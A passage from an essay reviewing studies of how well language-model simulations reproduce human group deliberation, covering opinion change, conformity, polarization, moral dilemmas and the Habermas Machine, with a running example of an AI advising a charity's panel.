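Researchers can isolate the effect of discussion by giving each simulated person the real person's starting opinion. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Every participant chatted with each of the other three in turn, and privately gave an opinion on a scale from 1 to 6 before and after. In the held-out test groups, the standard deviation of people's private opinions fell by 0.10. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, simulated the same people, it fell by 0.34. One participant began and ended convinced that the mainstream news was biased, but the simulated version of that participant claimed to have changed its mind and moved to the opposite end of the scale.

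Training the model on the human conversations reduced the fall to 0.06, slightly less than the human figure. It also helped two other small models. The trained models still made errors in predicting how individuals' opinions changed. Chuang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5-mini, and found that simulated groups agreed too readily without this training.

A newer model had the same problem with Wason's card puzzle. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used DeepSeek's V4 Flash to simulate 100 human groups that had discussed the puzzle, giving it each member's first answer. Of the 45 human groups in which every member had spoken, 51 per cent ended in full agreement. The simulated versions of those groups did so 85 per cent of the time, or 96 per cent with the model's reasoning mode on. Shao then replaced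 the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", so that the model couldn't rely on remembering the famous answer. With reasoning on, 99 per cent of the simulated groups agreed, and 74 per cent agreed on a wrong answer.

The simulated members' eagerness to please one another is part of the explanation, because hiding their messages from one another cut full agreement from 87 to 31 per cent in the ordinary mode. In the reasoning mode, though, 91 per cent of the groups agreed even when members couldn't see one another's messages. Jang and colleagues found something similar in simulated debates among groups of six citizens. With five of the six models, the groups finished with nearly the same split of opinion when each member saw only his or her own remarks. On most questions, GPT-6-sol's groups also ended with about the same views whether the members had all started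 on one side, all started on the other, or been evenly divided.

Simulated members seem to drift towards an answer the model tends to give. Real discussion groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs moved further apart, but such a simulation would probably have predicted they would end up agreeing.

The hardest test compared simulations with a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 per cent at first, 59.3 per cent after presentations and study materials, and 59.2 per cent after a three-day session. A prediction that the session would not change support would have been off by 0.1 points. Jang and colleagues simulated the panel with six models, each using 498 simulated members based on real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated members'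 initial support ranged from 29 to 89 per cent depending on the model. After the simulated debate, all six models had majorities against resuming, with support between 31 and 49 per cent.

The models didn't fail for lack of knowledge, since all six could state the panel's real recommendation when asked directly. They also responded strangely to one another. In every model, fewer simulated members changed sides when Jang and colleagues attributed an argument to a fellow participant than when they gave no source. When they labelled the same argument as the member's own earlier remark, between 81 and 93 per cent changed sides. (The comparison with the real session is imperfect, because the simulated one had no moderators or experts to question.)

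### Conformity and polarization among models

How often models yield to a majority varies greatly with the task, so Arthur can't trust a simulation to match how often people do. In an early study, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), one measure of conformity in Llama3-70B rose from 34 to 44 per cent as the number of earlier discussion rounds rose from one to five. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports how often 23 open-weight models gave up a correct answer when the rest of the group unanimously gave a wrong one. On average, they did so on 23 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 71 per cent of questions that asked them to recall a fact.

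In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), by contrast, the six models that could reliably solve the tasks conformed 10 per cent of the time, compared with the 32 per cent Asch reported in 1951. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, as people do. The most recent of these experiments, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), found conformity in every frontier model tested. The models moved readily towards an answer close to their own but hardly at all towards a distant one, and ten other participants often had no more effect than five.

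Arthur therefore can't correct a simulated panel by making every member a fixed amount more stubborn. Telling a model to resist its peers also makes it reject correct answers along with wrong ones.

Simulated opponents may be especially unreliable. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated chatbots that took the other side. The chatbots moved a long way towards the participants' opinions, which hardly changed. In Nemeth's experiments, a sincere dissenter made others think harder. A simulated critic that gives in after a few exchanges would be a poor substitute.

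The evidence on polarization is thinner. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested three models and found an average shift of −0.09 scale points after group discussion, so the usual human pattern didn't appear. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), networks of Llama 3.2 agents did drift towards extremes, more than a standard mathematical model of opinion did. But biased sources were steadily pulling those agents in one direction, so the two results don't conflict. Neither result suggests that a model would by itself reproduce what happened in Colorado.

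### Moral dilemmas again

Groups of models do resemble the groups in Munich on moral dilemmas. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), pairs and trios of the same model discussed dilemmas for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment. The six models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. All of them became more accepting of directly harming one person to help several, such as pushing somebody to save five others, although GPT-4.1 did so only in trios. Judgments about less direct harm, such as flipping a switch, didn't change significantly.

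The reasons for the shift seem to differ between people and models. Earlier research attributed the shift in people to greater sensitivity to consequences. GPT-4.1's groups became more willing to break a rule when the gain was large, while Llama 3.3's groups also became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall results. A simulation that matches people's verdicts for the wrong reason may be wrong about a different dilemma. It would also be wrong about groups like the Chinese and Japanese participants in earlier experiments, who became less willing to act after discussion.

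The members of each simulated group were copies of one another, so they had no private information to share, but discussion still changed their judgments. Discussion might likewise lead a committee of Hugh's copies to a view that Hugh would reject on his own. The experiment used only models from 2025 or earlier, so researchers would need to repeat it with current models before Arthur could rely on the results.

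### The Habermas Machine

An AI could also help real people reach a verdict. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They tested it with 5,734 participants in Britain, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

The members of a small group, usually five people, each spend five minutes writing down an opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines these predicted rankings to select the drafts that members see. The members then rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, and the system produces revised versions for them to rank again, all without the members talking to one another.

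The part that predicts each member's rankings does a small version of Arthur's job. Its task is easier than Arthur's would be, because it is given the member's opinion just beforehand and the member can correct its prediction a few minutes later.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The others preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals and couldn't revise their statements after criticism. The system used versions of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model, that the researchers had trained for the task. These did better than the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro working from instructions alone.

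Agreement within groups also increased. Tessler and colleagues measured it as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such move in every five groups. Agreement didn't rise when other participants only read and rated one another's opinions. The increase may not be due entirely to the machine, though, because opinions converged similarly in rounds where a human mediator's statement won.

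Minority opinions had a weight of 36 per cent in the revised statements, although people in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which people deliberate freely and nobody steers them towards agreement. Five people who write privately to a machine also haven't held the real discussion that Habermas required. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method omits the personal relationships people can form when they meet, and that it can't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) likewise notes that the method doesn't inform participants, whereas in New Haven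 people's views on the tax changed only after they had learned a good deal about it.

A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), says that common ground can include a clear account of what a group still disagrees about. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies another limit, that people still have to read and write as the discussion goes on. It proposes that AI representatives do this for them, which would bring back all the difficulties of predicting what people would say.

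Other forms of help carry different risks. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that 4,088 conversations between people and language models changed opinions in much the same way as deliberative polls had, except that the conversations spread opinions further apart while the polls had brought them closer together. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that a few AI agents in a group helped the humans settle on their own conventions, a moderate share of agents disrupted agreement, and a large share produced agreement on the agents' conventions. Arthur might be useful in one seat on the charity's panel, but it shouldn't fill most of the seats.

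### Whether an agreed statement is a considered judgment

Suppose the machine drafts this statement for the trustees: "The charity should help as many patients as it can, and should give people who rely on the clinic fair notice of any change." All five might sincerely endorse it even if their ratings of the move abroad still ranged from 20 to 90. Arthur would learn that he should give fair notice if the clinic closes, but not whether to close it. A system designed to find the most widely endorsed statement will tend to favour general statements like this, because a more specific one gives somebody a reason to object.

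Tessler and colleagues allow that people may endorse a statement because it came from a fair process, without fully sharing the view. Their surveys suggest another reason. In two-thirds of the rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did, but in 60 per cent of the rounds they said that their view hadn't changed. Both must have been true in at least a quarter of the rounds, so some people probably preferred the statement because it put what they already thought into better words. That is good evidence that they saw the statement as expressing their own view, but it doesn't show that they had reconsidered anything.

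The charity could ask each trustee to rate the move privately right after endorsing the statement, and again a month later with the evaluation reports in front of them, to find out whether they had reached a judgment that Arthur could use. If the ratings were still 70 points apart, the statement would have resolved very little of their disagreement.

### A faithful simulation and a rightful verdict

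The charity could test a simulated panel similarly. Before each of 40 real meetings, Arthur would record the rating it expected the panel to give. The charity would then check whether Arthur's forecasts were closer to the panel's final ratings than the average of the members' ratings from before the meeting. If not, simulating the discussion would have added nothing. If so, Hugh could reasonably use the forecasts for similar proposals and the same people. He would have less reason to trust them for a proposal unlike any of the 40, or for patients abroad whose real ratings nobody had collected.

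Successful forecasts, however many, would not show that Arthur should obey the panel. A perfect simulation of a mock jury would raise the damages just as real juries do, and the Gemini groups were most accurate when they reproduced the voters' preference for men. If Arthur removed such effects, the result might be better, but it would no longer predict what these people would decide. Comparing simulated groups with real ones can't show which influences to keep, so somebody has to decide that.

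An accurate prediction also can't replace a hearing for people entitled to one, as the clinic's patients may be. Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated participants shouldn't stand in for the public in policy decisions. They see more promise in using simulated debates to collect arguments for people to consider, though they couldn't test whether real citizens would make those arguments. Hugh could use such arguments as leads. If a simulated patient objects that the next town is too far, he could call the clinic and ask how people get there.
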